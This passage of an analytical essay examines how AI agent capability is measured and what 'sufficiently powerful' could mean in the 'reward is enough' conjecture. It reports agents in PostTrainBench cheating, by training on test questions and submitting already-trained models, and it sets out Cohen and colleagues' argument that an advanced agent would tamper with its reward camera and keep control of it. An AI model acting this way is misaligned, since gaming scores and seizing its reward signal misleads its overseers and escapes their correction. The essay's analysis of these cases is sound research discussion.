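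This matters because a task that a program can grade can also be used to train agents by reinforcement learning. METR acknowledges that this makes it hard to design gradable tasks that don't overestimate performance in real work. The essay *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real research, and that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew more slowly between June and October 2026 than the trend in METR's graph. The shorter horizons are not surprising, because the companies' data come from different tasks and a different way of judging success. The slower growth would be a more serious problem for extrapolating the trend.

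### One ability behind many scores

ARC-AGI-3 and the time horizon each measure performance on one kind of task. If the same agents tended to do well on every kind, a single number could summarise them all. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, provide the best evidence that it can, at least approximately. They collected 1,324 scores of 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks, which is about a fifth of all possible pairs, and fitted the formula

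score = σ(α(C − D)).

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The estimated abilities are 1.60 for GPT-4 and 2.65 for GPT-5. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and an α of 2, GPT-4 should score about 31% and GPT-5 about 79%. Because many benchmarks have some models in common, the method can also compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

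The research institute Epoch AI uses this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which now combines 41 benchmarks. The index's zero point and unit are arbitrary, like those of Fahrenheit and Celsius, so it makes no sense to say that GPT-5 is 1.7 times as capable as GPT-4. Differences between index values are meaningful only if the formula correctly describes how benchmark scores depend on ability.

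Any claim that progress is speeding up depends on that assumption. Ho and colleagues estimate that the ability of the best models grew by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.69 units a year afterwards. But when they tested their detection method on artificial data with no acceleration, it still detected acceleration 38% of the time on average.

The formula fits well for something so simple. The average R² is 0.81 for benchmarks with more than 40 scores, where 1 is a perfect fit and 0 is no better than always guessing the benchmark's average. For all benchmarks with more than 25 scores, it is 0.71. These figures somewhat overstate how well the formula predicts, because the researchers estimated the abilities from the same scores. A better test is whether C predicts something that wasn't part of the fit. It predicts the logarithm of METR's time horizon with an R² of 0.85, compared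 with a median of 0.62 for the individual benchmarks that had enough data.

Rankings on different benchmarks also tend to agree. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind and 0.68 for benchmarks of different kinds. However, Epoch AI warns that comparing models released years apart inflates these correlations, because the newer model is better at almost everything. Part of what the index measures may therefore be how recent a model is, which is less helpful for choosing between two models released in the same month.

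The exceptions form a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its ability predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for the combinations of benchmarks that explain most of the variation between models. The first combination, in which every benchmark counts positively, explains about half of the variation. The second is much weaker and barely distinguishable from noise. It combines strength in tasks that require many actions with weakness in vision and advanced mathematics, a profile typical of Claude models. The *ADELE technical blog* cites one study that found three abilities (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) and another that found only one.

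If a single number fully described ability, any two models would rank in the same order on every benchmark. The three agents in the running example don't, and Leike and Hutter proved that almost no two agents keep the same order across all computable environments. The one-ability formula therefore works because of the models companies have built and the benchmarks people have chosen. Nothing about agents in general guarantees that it works, so it could stop working.

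Epoch AI suggests two explanations for it. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, and developers can only raise or lower performance on all of them together. In a "contingent" world, many separate abilities rise together because customers want all of them and developers pay for the training each requires. Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds. The Claude profile is weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's concentration on coding didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data may be stronger evidence, although such training could also improve performance on other tasks.

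In the deep world, the conjecture could reasonably define "sufficiently powerful" as a cut-off on the index, since an agent above it should also cope with environments that nobody has tested. In the contingent world, the same agent might fail as soon as it met a task that its developers hadn't prepared it for. One could try to find out which world we live in by testing models on unusual tasks and checking whether the results follow the index, but outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, so they can't tell which tasks would be unusual.

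## Using a measure as a reward: agents that design agents

The measures discussed so far describe existing agents. In *Can reinforcement learning learn itself?*, Alexander wanted to use a measure to reward one agent for designing another.

Silver and colleagues argue that reward is enough for perception, language, social intelligence and several other abilities. Alexander thinks they generalise from these examples to everything human intelligence can do. People can also design reinforcement learning agents, such as Q-learning, DQN and PPO. An artificial general intelligence should be able to do whatever people can, so it should be able to design good agents too. Alexander concludes that if reinforcement learning leads to general intelligence, there should be environments that teach agents to design agents by rewarding them for it.

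Researchers could never settle the question by testing one ability at a time. After showing that an agent can learn chess, they would have to show that an agent can learn to design agents that learn chess, then that an agent can learn to design agents that design such agents, and so on. Alexander hoped to avoid this endless series of tests with an environment that rewards agent design in general.

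The conjecture may not need such an environment. An agent that became generally intelligent by pursuing other rewards could presumably design agents when asked. Alexander replies that we couldn't be sure other rewards require agent design, because a clever agent might find a way to earn them without it, just as agents learn to exploit bugs in video games. That is a good reason to test the ability directly, but it doesn't show that the ability can only arise from a direct reward.

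### The environment step by step

Alexander calls the environment M_f, where f is any agent measure. It repeats these steps forever:

1. Generate a pseudo-random number *k*.
2. Display a request to write, in *k* keystrokes, the code of a child agent and a mathematical proof that the code really is an agent.
3. Apply f to the child. If the child or the proof is missing or invalid, the score is −1.
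4. Give the parent agent this score as its reward.

Each keystroke is one action. In a workshop version of the paper, Alexander gives the parent a reward of 0 until it has used all *k* keystrokes and requires it to pad its submission if it finishes early.

In his illustration, the parent types gibberish and repeatedly earns −1 until, by luck, it types "always take action 0" with a valid proof and earns 0.000000000013. It then gradually learns to do better. That first success could take a very long time. If the keyboard has 30 keys and exactly one submission of 50 keystrokes is valid, a parent typing at random needs about 10^74 attempts on average to find it. A parent that could already write code would have a much better chance of succeeding.

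Some measures can't serve as f. The Legg-Hutter score is incomputable, so no computer could run M_f with it, and a comparator doesn't return a number. Alexander suggests trying the computable measures of Legg and Veness or Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, with agents such as DQN and PPO as parents. If these agents produced good children, that would be evidence for the conjecture. He doubts that they would produce children better than themselves.

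### Why the environment fixes the number of keystrokes

If parents could choose the length of their submissions, they might earn the most reward by writing many simple children. Suppose a child that scores 1 takes 10 keystrokes to write, while every better child takes at least 100 and scores at most 2. In 100 keystrokes, a parent could earn 10 by writing the simple child ten times, but at most 2 by writing one better child. If the environment instead sets *k* to 100, the parent has to pad the simple child's submission and earns only 1 for it, so a better child earns more.

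Designers sometimes want quick rewards. *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) describes agents that write machine-learning scripts and learn to use time efficiently. One of these agents chose a simple statistical model, while an agent with ordinary training chose a method that builds 1,200 decision trees. M_f counts only keystrokes, so a parent has no reason to save computing time unless f accounts for it.

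### Why the child needs a proof

A program that runs forever on some history never chooses an action there, so it is not an agent, and a measure that tests it might never return a score. But no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it is an agent. For any program P, one can write a child that first runs P and then takes the same action on every turn. This child is an agent if and only if P finishes, so a procedure that could always tell would also solve the halting problem. Rice's theorem extends this result to every non-trivial question about what programs compute.

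Alexander therefore makes the parent supply a proof, which a computer can check. But whatever axioms we choose, some genuine agents have no proof. We could search through all proofs, list the agents they certify, and define a new agent that differs from the first on one history, from the second on another, and so on. If the axioms prove only true statements, the new agent always produces an action, but it can't be on the list.

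This hardly matters in practice, because it is easy to prove that an ordinary neural network finishes its calculation. It would be even simpler to set a time limit and have the environment press a default button whenever the child exceeded it, because then every program would count as an agent.

### A high score does not guarantee good children

A high overall score doesn't guarantee that an agent does well in M_f, because a measure combines performance across many environments and M_f is only one of them. Alexander compares this to an election, where a candidate can win a large share of the votes without winning a particular person's vote. He notes that if every agent with a high enough score did well in M_f, the conjecture would in a sense be trivially true.

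If E2 in the running example were the agent-design environment, agent A would earn only 0.1 for designing agents, yet still have the highest Legg-Hutter score on the machine where the three programs had 2, 4 and 5 bits. The real M_f, like chess, would hardly affect the Legg-Hutter score, because its program has to include f and a proof checker, which makes it long.

### Alexander's answers to objections

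Alexander argues that general intelligence should include what people can do on a sabbatical, or in a large, well-funded team with supercomputers, as well as what they can do while a lion attacks, although an artificial system may need similar resources. This is a reply to the objection that designing agents is too difficult and takes too many resources to expect of an agent with limited memory that has to act in real time. The reply seems right, since Silver and colleagues want to explain human abilities in general.

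Evolution produced human intelligence, but Alexander argues against treating it as reinforcement learning, because it doesn't give out rewards and it is hard to say what the reward would be. The number of offspring would be a poor reward, since a mutation could increase both fertility and sensitivity to heat, spread for many generations, and then kill all its carriers in a heat wave. An organism's fitness depends on the fitness of its descendants, and there is no obvious way to turn that into one number. Still, evolution produced people who design agents, so a process can lead to agent design without anyone measuring how good the designers are.

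The conjecture would also be trivial if people were already reinforcement learning agents whose environment is the world. Alexander thinks this is at best an approximation, like treating the universe as Newtonian. Silver and colleagues count an agent's body as part of its environment. The brain is part of the body, so it is unclear what part of a person would be the agent.

Another objection is that agent design is easy to reward, because an environment could reward agents for typing out the code of some existing agent. Alexander answers that typing out the code requires no ingenuity, just as teaching one fixed chess strategy doesn't teach chess. He concedes that the objection shows how hard it is to define rewarding agent design.

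Alexander also tentatively concludes that no environment could reward an agent for typing its own code, but his argument, which he calls informal, doesn't rule out such a reward. Suppose an environment shows an agent its own code and asks it to act differently from the agent with that code. If the agent knew both that the code was its own and that the code was a genuine agent, it could safely run the code, see what it was about to do and do something else, which is a contradiction. So it can't know both. But some programs print their own code, and they don't need to know that the code is theirs.

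Finally, reinforcement learning could help people build general intelligence indirectly, for example by improving computer chips. Alexander agrees, but says that this would not make reinforcement learning a direct path, because by the same logic one could claim that a word processor is enough for general intelligence.

### A learning rule discovered by machine

The closest real experiment comes from Google DeepMind, and its authors include Silver and Singh, who also co-wrote *Reward is enough*. In 2020, *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues) called it an open question whether a machine could find alternatives to basic concepts of reinforcement learning. Five years later, *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025), the web page for a paper in *Nature*, announced a learning rule that outperforms many human-designed ones.

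A learning rule determines how an agent changes in response to experience. DiscoRL is a learning rule in the form of a neural network, though such rules are usually written as equations. The network takes in an agent's actions, rewards and predictions, and outputs the action probabilities and predictions that the agent should move towards (Gaspard, *GREMLIN*, 2026). It starts with random settings, so at first agents learn nothing useful from it. Many agents, each in its own environment, learn by the same rule. The researchers then calculate how small changes to the rule would affect the agents' performance, adjust the rule to improve their performance, and repeat the process. Finally, they freeze the rule and use it to train new agents.

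Oh and colleagues discovered a first version, Disco57, on 57 Atari games and tested it on Procgen and DMLab-30, two collections of tasks not used in its discovery. They then added these collections to the training environments to discover Disco103, and tested both versions on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. They report that DiscoRL beat or was competitive with the best existing methods on several benchmarks. It also performed well in unseen environments with very different observations and actions, and it improved as they used more varied environments for discovery.

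Small independent tests have been less favourable. Gaspard used small networks and, in the Atari games, gave them the console's memory contents instead of images. Disco103 beat DQN on only two of six tasks. It scored 874 to DQN's 409 in Q\*bert and 441 to 389 in Seaquest, but the Seaquest scores varied so much between runs that the difference could easily be luck. In Breakout, it scored 1.6 to DQN's 9.2. The test conditions differ too much from DeepMind's for these results to contradict the original ones.

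*Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (Luo, 2026) also found mixed results. Disco103 beat DQN 0.94 to 0.77 in a continuous ball-catching task but lost 0.73 to 0.96 in a tracking task. When Luo reversed the controls in a catching game, Disco103 seemed to adapt better than DQN, but the advantage disappeared when both could store the same amount of past experience. So whether the discovered rule is better than a human-designed one depends on the task and the set-up.

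DiscoRL meets part of Alexander's challenge. An automated process used the rewards of the "children" to improve their learning rule, and the rule it found also works in new environments. But no agent designed the rule. The parent in M_f is a reinforcement learning agent that gets a score for what it types and has to work out how to improve, whereas DeepMind's researchers wrote a procedure that calculates directly how to improve the rule. They also searched only for a learning rule, which is one part of an agent, and the discovered rule doesn't design further rules or agents. Alexander explicitly excludes agents that merely update their own behaviour. He says that to design an agent, a parent has to write down code, just as it would write down the words of a poem.

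### Language models as parents

Language models can write the code for reinforcement learning algorithms. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) lets them change an algorithm's learning logic but not its network or optimiser, so any improvement comes from the learning rule. *RLDISCOVER* (2026) reports a median improvement of about 40% over its own baseline version of SAC, a standard algorithm, on 17 tasks. An evolutionary search like this uses the score to select among programs, but doesn't have to train the language model that writes them.

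In *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), the parents are AI agents and the children are small language models. Each agent had ten hours on one graphics processor to train a model for a particular benchmark. The best agent's children averaged 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the same models before this training and 51.1% for the versions their developers trained. This measures how well the parents train their children, but the parents don't learn from the scores.

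Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, trained the parent too. They recorded leading models training children, kept only the runs in which the child improved and the parent wasn't caught cheating, and taught a smaller model to imitate those runs. The smaller model's PostTrainBench score rose from 13.1 to 30.0. It learned to produce better children by imitation rather than from reward. The agents that learn to write machine-learning scripts do learn from reward, but their scripts don't produce reinforcement learning agents. These projects separately cover most of the pieces of M_f, but none combines them.

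### Why a good ranking can be a bad target

A measure can rank every child correctly and still give the parent the wrong incentive. Suppose a parent can write a simple child that scores 0.6 or attempt an ambitious one that scores 0.9. The ambitious attempt succeeds 80% of the time and otherwise earns −1, so its expected reward is 0.52, and the parent should choose the simple child. If we square the children's scores but keep the −1 for failure, the children's order stays the same. But the simple child now earns 0.36 and the ambitious attempt has an expected reward of 0.448, so the parent should switch. The distances between scores therefore matter when we use the scores as rewards.

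A more serious problem is that a measure may rank existing agents correctly but be badly wrong about agents that nobody has built yet. An average over 57 Atari games may be good enough to compare DQN with Agent57. But a parent rewarded with this average will look for any child that scores well, including one that has only memorised good moves for these games. The harness that replays human moves on ARC-AGI-3's public games scores 100% in much the same way. A measure is a safe target only if it is right about the highest-scoring children the parent can find, however unusual.

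Some agents in PostTrainBench exploited the score. The rules forbade training on the test questions, but some agents did so, and one submitted a model that its developer had already trained. A language model that checked the runs flagged 23 violations by five agents. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score and the most violations, 12 in 84 runs. Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents are better at finding opportunities to exploit the score. The evidence for this is weak, since Gemini 3.1 Pro came second without any violations.

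Rank and colleagues gave flagged runs the untrained model's score, much as METR counts cheating as failure when it calculates a time horizon. This is reasonable in an evaluation, but using the score as a reward would still reward any cheating the checker missed, so the parent could learn to cheat in ways that are harder to detect.

Even without cheating, an agent can produce a model that is less useful than its score suggests. One agent trained a version of Google's Gemma model that scored 89% at calling software functions, compared with 67% for Google's own version. But the agent had trained its version for this one test, while Google had trained its own for general use.

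New tasks for each child would make memorising useless. *DiscoGen* (2026) scores learning algorithms on hidden games as well as visible ones, and the AIQ test can draw new random programs each time. But this doesn't help if the measure's tasks differ from the ones we care about. Gaspard trained a learning rule on 16 games generated from random neural networks. On four new games of the same kind, it closed an average of 96% of the gap between random play and DQN. On six tasks designed by people, it closed 19% to 65% of the gap between the untrained rule and DQN. Gaspard points out that the cause could be too little training, too little variety in the generated games, or both.

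## Defining "sufficiently powerful" by guaranteed performance

Whether an agent is "sufficiently powerful" is a yes-or-no question, so we only need a criterion that separates the agents that qualify from those that don't. This criterion is itself an agent measure, since it returns 1 for agents that qualify and 0 for the rest, so Alexander is right in a trivial sense that the phrase needs a measure. This doesn't mean we need a graded score, which would also compare agents within each group.

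In the running example, suppose we require a score of at least 0.25 in every environment. C qualifies with 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0. A fails because it scores 0.1 in E2, and B fails because it scores 0.2 in E3. We didn't add or weight the scores, so changing the reference machine wouldn't affect the result. We also didn't have to decide whether A is better than B.

But someone still has to choose the threshold. If we require at least 0.8 in E1, only A qualifies, and if we require at least 0.55 in two of the three environments, only B does. All three thresholds satisfy the uncontroversial rule that if an agent qualifies, so does any agent that does at least as well in every environment.

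Alexander needs a graded score for his agent-design environment. With a pass/fail measure, the parent would get the same reward for a child that just missed the threshold as for one that fell far short, and no extra reward for improving a child that had already passed.

A fixed requirement such as 0.25 is also too strict in some environments. If even the best possible agent earned only 0.2 in one of them, no agent could qualify. It makes more sense to compare each agent with the best possible one.

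### Failure rates and the depth of goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines capable agents by such a comparison. The paper's environments have a finite number of states, and each action leads from one state to another with fixed probabilities. The agent pursues goals instead of collecting rewards. A simple goal is to reach a certain state or take a certain action, either now, on the next step or eventually. A more complex goal can combine simple goals in sequence or as alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot could meet its goal either by repairing a machine in a series of steps or by finding an engineer and reporting the fault.

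The *depth* of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. An agent has a *failure rate* of at most δ up to depth *n* if, for every goal of depth *n* or less,

probability of success ≥ (1 − δ) × highest possible probability of success.

If the best possible robot succeeds 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, our robot has to succeed at least 72% of the time. If we treat success as a reward of 1, the probability of success is the expected total reward, V. The definition therefore sets a minimum V for each goal and never adds up V across goals.

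Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of such an agent reveal how its environment works. Let *p* be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. By giving the agent suitable goals and watching what it does, we can calculate an estimate p̂ that satisfies

|p̂ − *p*| ≤ √(2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

Suppose *p* is 0.2, the failure rate is 0.1 and the depth is 101. The bound is then √(0.32/90), or about 0.06, so the estimate lies between 0.14 and 0.26. The same bound holds for an agent with a failure rate of 0.9 if it can handle goals of depth 901. Even an agent that does far worse than the best possible one must therefore contain accurate information about its environment, if it maintains its failure rate on very deep goals.

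Richens and colleagues call a set of such estimates a *world model*. They conclude that there is no "model-free" path to general agents. Model-free methods such as Q-learning learn what to do without explicitly learning to predict the environment. If such a method produced a general agent, that agent would still contain a world model.

The formula also works in reverse, so once we decide how accurate the world model should be, we can calculate a cut-off for "sufficiently powerful" that is certain to be high enough. For example, the error is at most 0.05 for every transition if (*n* − 1)(1 − δ) is at least 200, because *p*(1 − *p*) is never more than 1/4. An agent with a failure rate of 10% meets this condition at depth 224, and one with a failure rate of 50% meets it at depth 401.

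### How a choice between two bets reveals a probability

The proof makes the agent choose between two bets. Suppose pulling a lever opens a hatch with probability 0.3, and the agent has to pull it ten times. If it starts by pressing a red button, it succeeds if the hatch opens at most *k* times. If it starts with a blue button, it succeeds if the hatch opens more than *k* times. The agent can't influence how often the hatch opens, so all it can do is choose the better bet.

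| *k* | Red: at most *k* openings | Blue: more than *k* openings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 |

The best possible agent presses blue when *k* is 2 or less and red when it is 3 or more. An observer who knows nothing about the hatch can see the agent switch to red at 3 and estimate the probability as 3/10. These goals have a depth of 21, one for the button and two for each pull.

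An agent with a failure rate of 0.5 may choose the worse bet if it is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one. The worse bet meets this condition when *k* is 2 or 3, but not when *k* is 1 or 4. The agent therefore switches to red at 2, 3 or 4, and the estimate is between 0.2 and 0.4. With more pulls, the share of openings varies less, so the switch gives a more precise estimate of the probability.

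The agent doesn't have to be good at every goal for this to work. For each probability they estimate, Richens and colleagues need only about as many goals as the maximum depth. But each goal can include a huge number of alternatives. For example, the hatch can open exactly three times out of ten in 120 different orders. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, uses goals with only two alternatives, such as three openings in a row or five failures in a row. With these goals, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to (log *n*)/*n*, faster than the 1/√*n* in the original formula.

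### Objections to the theorem

The theorem is about information in the agent's behaviour. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show that the agent plans with a world model, or what the agent knows in any deeper sense. Their paper appears in the conference proceedings as *General agents need world models*, but "contain" describes the result better than "need", because the observer calculates the probabilities rather than the agent. The conclusion also sounds stronger than it is because people use "world model" for many things, including video generators and simulators. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls the term "surprisingly ambiguous" and notes that one can view even a rule for choosing actions as implicitly containing a model of the world.

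The agent may also know little about rare events. If an action causes an accident with probability 0.001, the error bound at depth 101 and a failure rate of 0.1 is about 0.0047, almost five times that probability. An agent could therefore qualify even if its behaviour did not show that the accident was possible.

Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is optimal only for goals it must reach on the next step, its choices can't be used to infer any useful bounds on the environment's transition probabilities, because such an agent needs to know only which action is most likely to work, not how likely it is to work.

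The theorem assumes that the agent sees the complete state of the environment, that the probabilities never change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. It also assumes that the agent never chooses at random. Cifuentes extends it to agents that do, as long as the failure rate is below one half. Above that, an agent could toss a coin between red and blue every time and always have at least half the best possible chance of success, so we could learn nothing from its choices.

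He also extends the theorem to agents that can't see the complete state, even if all states look the same to them. Such an agent never knows where it is, but the goals have no time limit, so after choosing its bet, it can move at random until it has happened to pull the lever ten times. It only has to know which bet is more likely to succeed. Cifuentes points out that the result might no longer hold if slow agents were penalized. The result also fails if we define goals by what the agent sees, because an agent to which everything looks the same then has nothing to learn. These extensions are therefore less relevant to realistic agents than they seem.

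A more serious criticism is that hardly any agent could meet the standard. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) consider agents that don't choose at random and whose actions depend only on the goal and the current state. They prove that unless such an agent is optimal, no failure rate below 100% holds for goals of every depth. Intuitively, small shortfalls multiply. An agent that is 1% less likely than the best agent to succeed at each of 100 independent steps has only about 37% of the best agent's chance of completing them all.

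This is consistent with Richens and colleagues, who set a maximum depth, but it shows that a guarantee has to name a depth and that a single weak spot can ruin it. Lu and colleagues note that success at a task on a website often depends on one step, such as logging in, while errors elsewhere may not matter, so they propose certifying individual transitions. For *p* = 0.2, a failure rate of 0.1 and a depth of 101, their bound is about 0.026 instead of 0.06, but 0.02 of this remains no matter how deep the goals are. Their algorithm also requires the true probability as an input, so it can only check whether an agent understands a known environment.

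The experiments by Richens and colleagues suggest that the strict standard may not be necessary. They trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, however long it trained, so the theorem guaranteed nothing. But the average error of the recovered probabilities fell as the agents mastered deeper goals, at about the rate in the formula. This result is encouraging, but it comes from only one small artificial environment.

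Even if we accept the theorem, it doesn't fit Silver and colleagues' conjecture very well. Their agent maximises one reward, whereas the agent in the theorem has to pursue any goal we give it. In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, there are 5^20 ways to assign an action to each state, so learning which one an agent follows for a single reward gives us at most about 46 bits of information. That is far too little to determine up to 1,900 separate probabilities. In the theorem, we get the information by changing the goal and observing how the agent responds.

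### Regret and long-run optimality

The failure rate also has to hold from the agent's first action. A learning algorithm that still had to learn how the lever works would not qualify, so the standard suits trained policies better than the learners in the conjecture. A standard for learners has to allow for mistakes they make while learning.

*Regret* is how much less reward an agent gets than the best possible agent would get in the same environment. A *regret bound* limits how large regret can become after a given number of turns. For example, if an agent's expected regret after *T* turns is never more than 2√*T*, it loses on average at most 20 over the first 100 turns (0.2 per turn) and at most 200 over the first 10,000 (0.02 per turn). Such an agent can make mistakes at first, but it has to learn from them within a known time.

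*Asymptotic optimality* is a weaker condition. It requires only that the agent's expected future reward approach the highest possible from its current situation. There is no deadline, so an agent could do nothing for a billion turns, then start to learn, and still be asymptotically optimal. No finite experiment could therefore prove that an agent lacks this property.

*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) examines both conditions for an agent that assigns a probability to each environment it might be in. The agent picks an environment at random according to these probabilities, acts for a while as if that one were real, then updates the probabilities and picks again. The agent is asymptotically optimal on average in any class of environments that we can list one by one, such as the computable ones. The regret bound also requires the assumption that the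 agent can recover from its mistakes.

### Traps

Some mistakes are permanent. Suppose an agent must press one of two buttons. In one environment, pressing left leads to a total reward of 1, and pressing right means the agent never gets any reward. In another, the outcomes are swapped. The agent can't tell which environment it is in until it has pressed a button. If it presses left with probability *q*, its expected total reward is *q* in the first environment and 1 − *q* in the second, so its regret is at least 1/2 in one of them.

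A choice that can permanently ruin an agent's prospects is called a *trap*. Because of traps, no agent, however intelligent, can have low regret in every computable environment. A regret bound therefore needs an assumption that excludes them. Richens and colleagues exclude them by assuming that the agent can get from any state to any other.

Asymptotic optimality doesn't need such an assumption because it compares the agent with the best possible agent in the same situation. After pressing the wrong button, the agent earns nothing, but no other agent could earn anything in its place. Its shortfall is zero, so it qualifies despite its mistake. An agent that ruined its prospects immediately would meet the condition sooner than one that was still learning.

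The condition can even force an agent into a trap. Suppose an agent earns 0.5 per turn and has never pressed a red button. In one environment, pressing it raises the reward to 1 per turn forever, and in another, it lowers the reward to 0 forever. An agent that is asymptotically optimal in both must almost certainly press the button eventually, since it would otherwise miss the higher reward in the first. But the two environments look identical until it presses the button, so it will also press it in the second.

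For example, if the agent that picks environments at random considers the good environment 5% likely and the bad one 95% likely, it presses the button in 5% of rounds. Unless it sees something that changes these probabilities, it is more likely than not to have pressed the button after 14 rounds.

An agent that maximises its expected reward would leave the button alone, because pressing it gives an expected reward of only 0.05 per turn. This agent isn't asymptotically optimal, since it would never discover that the button was good. The 2016 paper notes that adding an exploration component could make it asymptotically optimal, but then it would take the same risk. I would not count the cautious agent's failure against it, and most people would probably prefer it to the one that presses the button.

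People often avoid traps because they already know something about them. For example, they know that starting a nuclear war would be a bad idea without having to try it. A useful definition of "sufficiently powerful" therefore has to assume something about the environment or about what the agent knows at the start.

### Listing what an advanced agent can do

In *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) use "advanced" much as Silver and colleagues use "sufficiently powerful", but they state one by one their assumptions about what an advanced agent can do.

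In Cohen and colleagues' main example, a box displays a number that indicates how well things are going in the world. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. The agent can't tell at first whether its reward depends on the number on the box or on what the camera sees. It could find out by holding a piece of paper with a higher number in front of the camera. They argue that an advanced agent would probably do so and then try to keep control of what the camera sees.

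They assume that the agent is at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about its environment, and that it understands the costs and benefits of learning and acts rationally on them. They also assume that it has no strong bias against the hypothesis that its reward depends on the camera, and that it can probably beat a less capable agent in any game that it is possible to win. Lastly, they assume that the agent loses little by running the experiment with the paper, and that an agent with enough possible actions can probably achieve anything that we have no theoretical reason to consider impossible.

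These assumptions are much vaguer than a failure rate and a depth, and no standard test measures how well an agent forms hypotheses. But unlike the phrase "sufficiently powerful", they allow someone who rejects the conclusion to say which assumption is false, and researchers to look for evidence about each one separately.

### Five readings of the conjecture

Silver and colleagues' conjecture can be testable, trivial or circular, depending on what the phrase means.

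Suppose "sufficiently powerful" means scoring above a stated cut-off on a measure we can calculate. If the conjecture is that all such agents become intelligent when they learn in a rich environment, a single clear failure refutes it. If the cut-off is human-level scores in all 57 Atari games, Agent57 already looks like a counterexample. But the measure must not also be our definition of intelligence. Legg and Hutter offer their score as a definition of intelligence, so if we also used it to define "sufficiently powerful", the conjecture would only mean that agents with a high enough score have a high score.

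We could instead claim that some level of power is enough without specifying it. No experiment can refute this, because after every failure we can suppose that the level is higher. Sometimes we can refute it mathematically. For example, if intelligence requires an agent to keep adapting, no level below the maximum is enough on the Legg-Hutter measure with discounted rewards, because an agent can exceed any such level by copying AIXI for long enough and then repeating one action forever. The claim is also trivially true if no agent can reach the level. The conjecture avoids this by saying that intelligence could emerge "in practice". As Alexander points out, if people can't design good enough agents, reinforcement learning is not a practical path to general intelligence, whether or not it is a path at all.

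A third reading claims that if agents keep improving indefinitely, each ability that makes up intelligence will eventually appear. Even then, there might never be an agent that has them all, because the first agent in an endless series could have one ability, the second two, the third three and so on. Experiments can't refute this reading either, since a missing ability may still appear later.

It can also become trivial. Alexander quotes Silver and colleagues, who conclude that if an agent can continually adjust its behaviour to improve its reward, "any abilities that are repeatedly demanded by its environment must ultimately be produced". If a series of agents approaches the highest possible reward, and that reward is out of reach without a certain ability, the ability must appear. But continual improvement doesn't guarantee this. An agent whose reward rises from 0.5 to 0.55, then to 0.575,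 with each gain half the last, improves forever without reaching 0.6. On this reading, the conjecture has content only if it includes the claim that real learning algorithms won't get stuck.

The fourth reading is guaranteed performance on a stated class of tasks. If the class includes everything that people can do, the conjecture is trivial, because almost anyone would call an agent that does well on all of it intelligent. If the class is narrow, the conjecture is probably false. The conjecture is most interesting when the tasks are simple and the conclusion is about something else. Richens and colleagues' theorem has this form, since it shows that success at navigation goals implies knowledge of the environment. They argue that this knowledge is in principle enough for any task in that environment, although an agent would also need to be able to plan with it.

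This definition is testable, but it is easier to show that an agent doesn't meet it than that it does. One task on which the agent clearly falls short is enough to rule it out. If the agent meets the standard on 300 tasks chosen at random from the class, we can be about 95% confident that it would fail on fewer than 1% of the tasks in the class. It might still fail on some, and those may be important. A guarantee that covers every task requires a proof or a class small enough to test completely.

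Finally, the phrase could mean "powerful enough to yield intelligence", which makes the conjecture circular unless it also says that such agents exist and that they learn only by maximising reward. Someone who believes that a single reward can never produce general intelligence would reject that claim. Failed attempts to build such an agent could not refute it, although one intelligent agent trained this way would confirm it.

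### Can the conjecture leave its threshold open?

Silver and colleagues could reply that a conjecture doesn't have to specify a threshold. Mathematicians often make claims about "sufficiently large" numbers. In 1937, Ivan Vinogradov proved that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes without showing how large the number had to be, and others could then look for the threshold. Similarly, researchers could build increasingly powerful agents and see when intelligence emerges. It would be unreasonable to expect anyone to know the threshold in advance.

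This seems a good defence of leaving the threshold open, but Vinogradov's theorem was clear because everyone agrees which of two numbers is larger. People don't agree in the same way on which of two agents is more powerful, so someone looking for the threshold from agent A doesn't know whether to look for agents that do better in E1 or in E2.

We could use the uncontroversial rule that an agent is at least as powerful as another if it does at least as well in every environment. The conjecture would then be that there is some agent C such that C and all agents at least as powerful as C become intelligent. This requires neither a score nor a stated threshold. But if we count all computable environments, Leike and Hutter's theorem makes the conjecture nearly empty, because no deterministic agent that really behaves differently from C is at least as powerful as C.

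This problem disappears if we count only a limited class of tasks. Many agents could do at least as well as C in E1, E2 and E3. So Silver and colleagues can leave the threshold open, but they have to say which tasks count. They should also say how much failure would change their minds, since otherwise they could explain every failure by saying the agent wasn't powerful enough.
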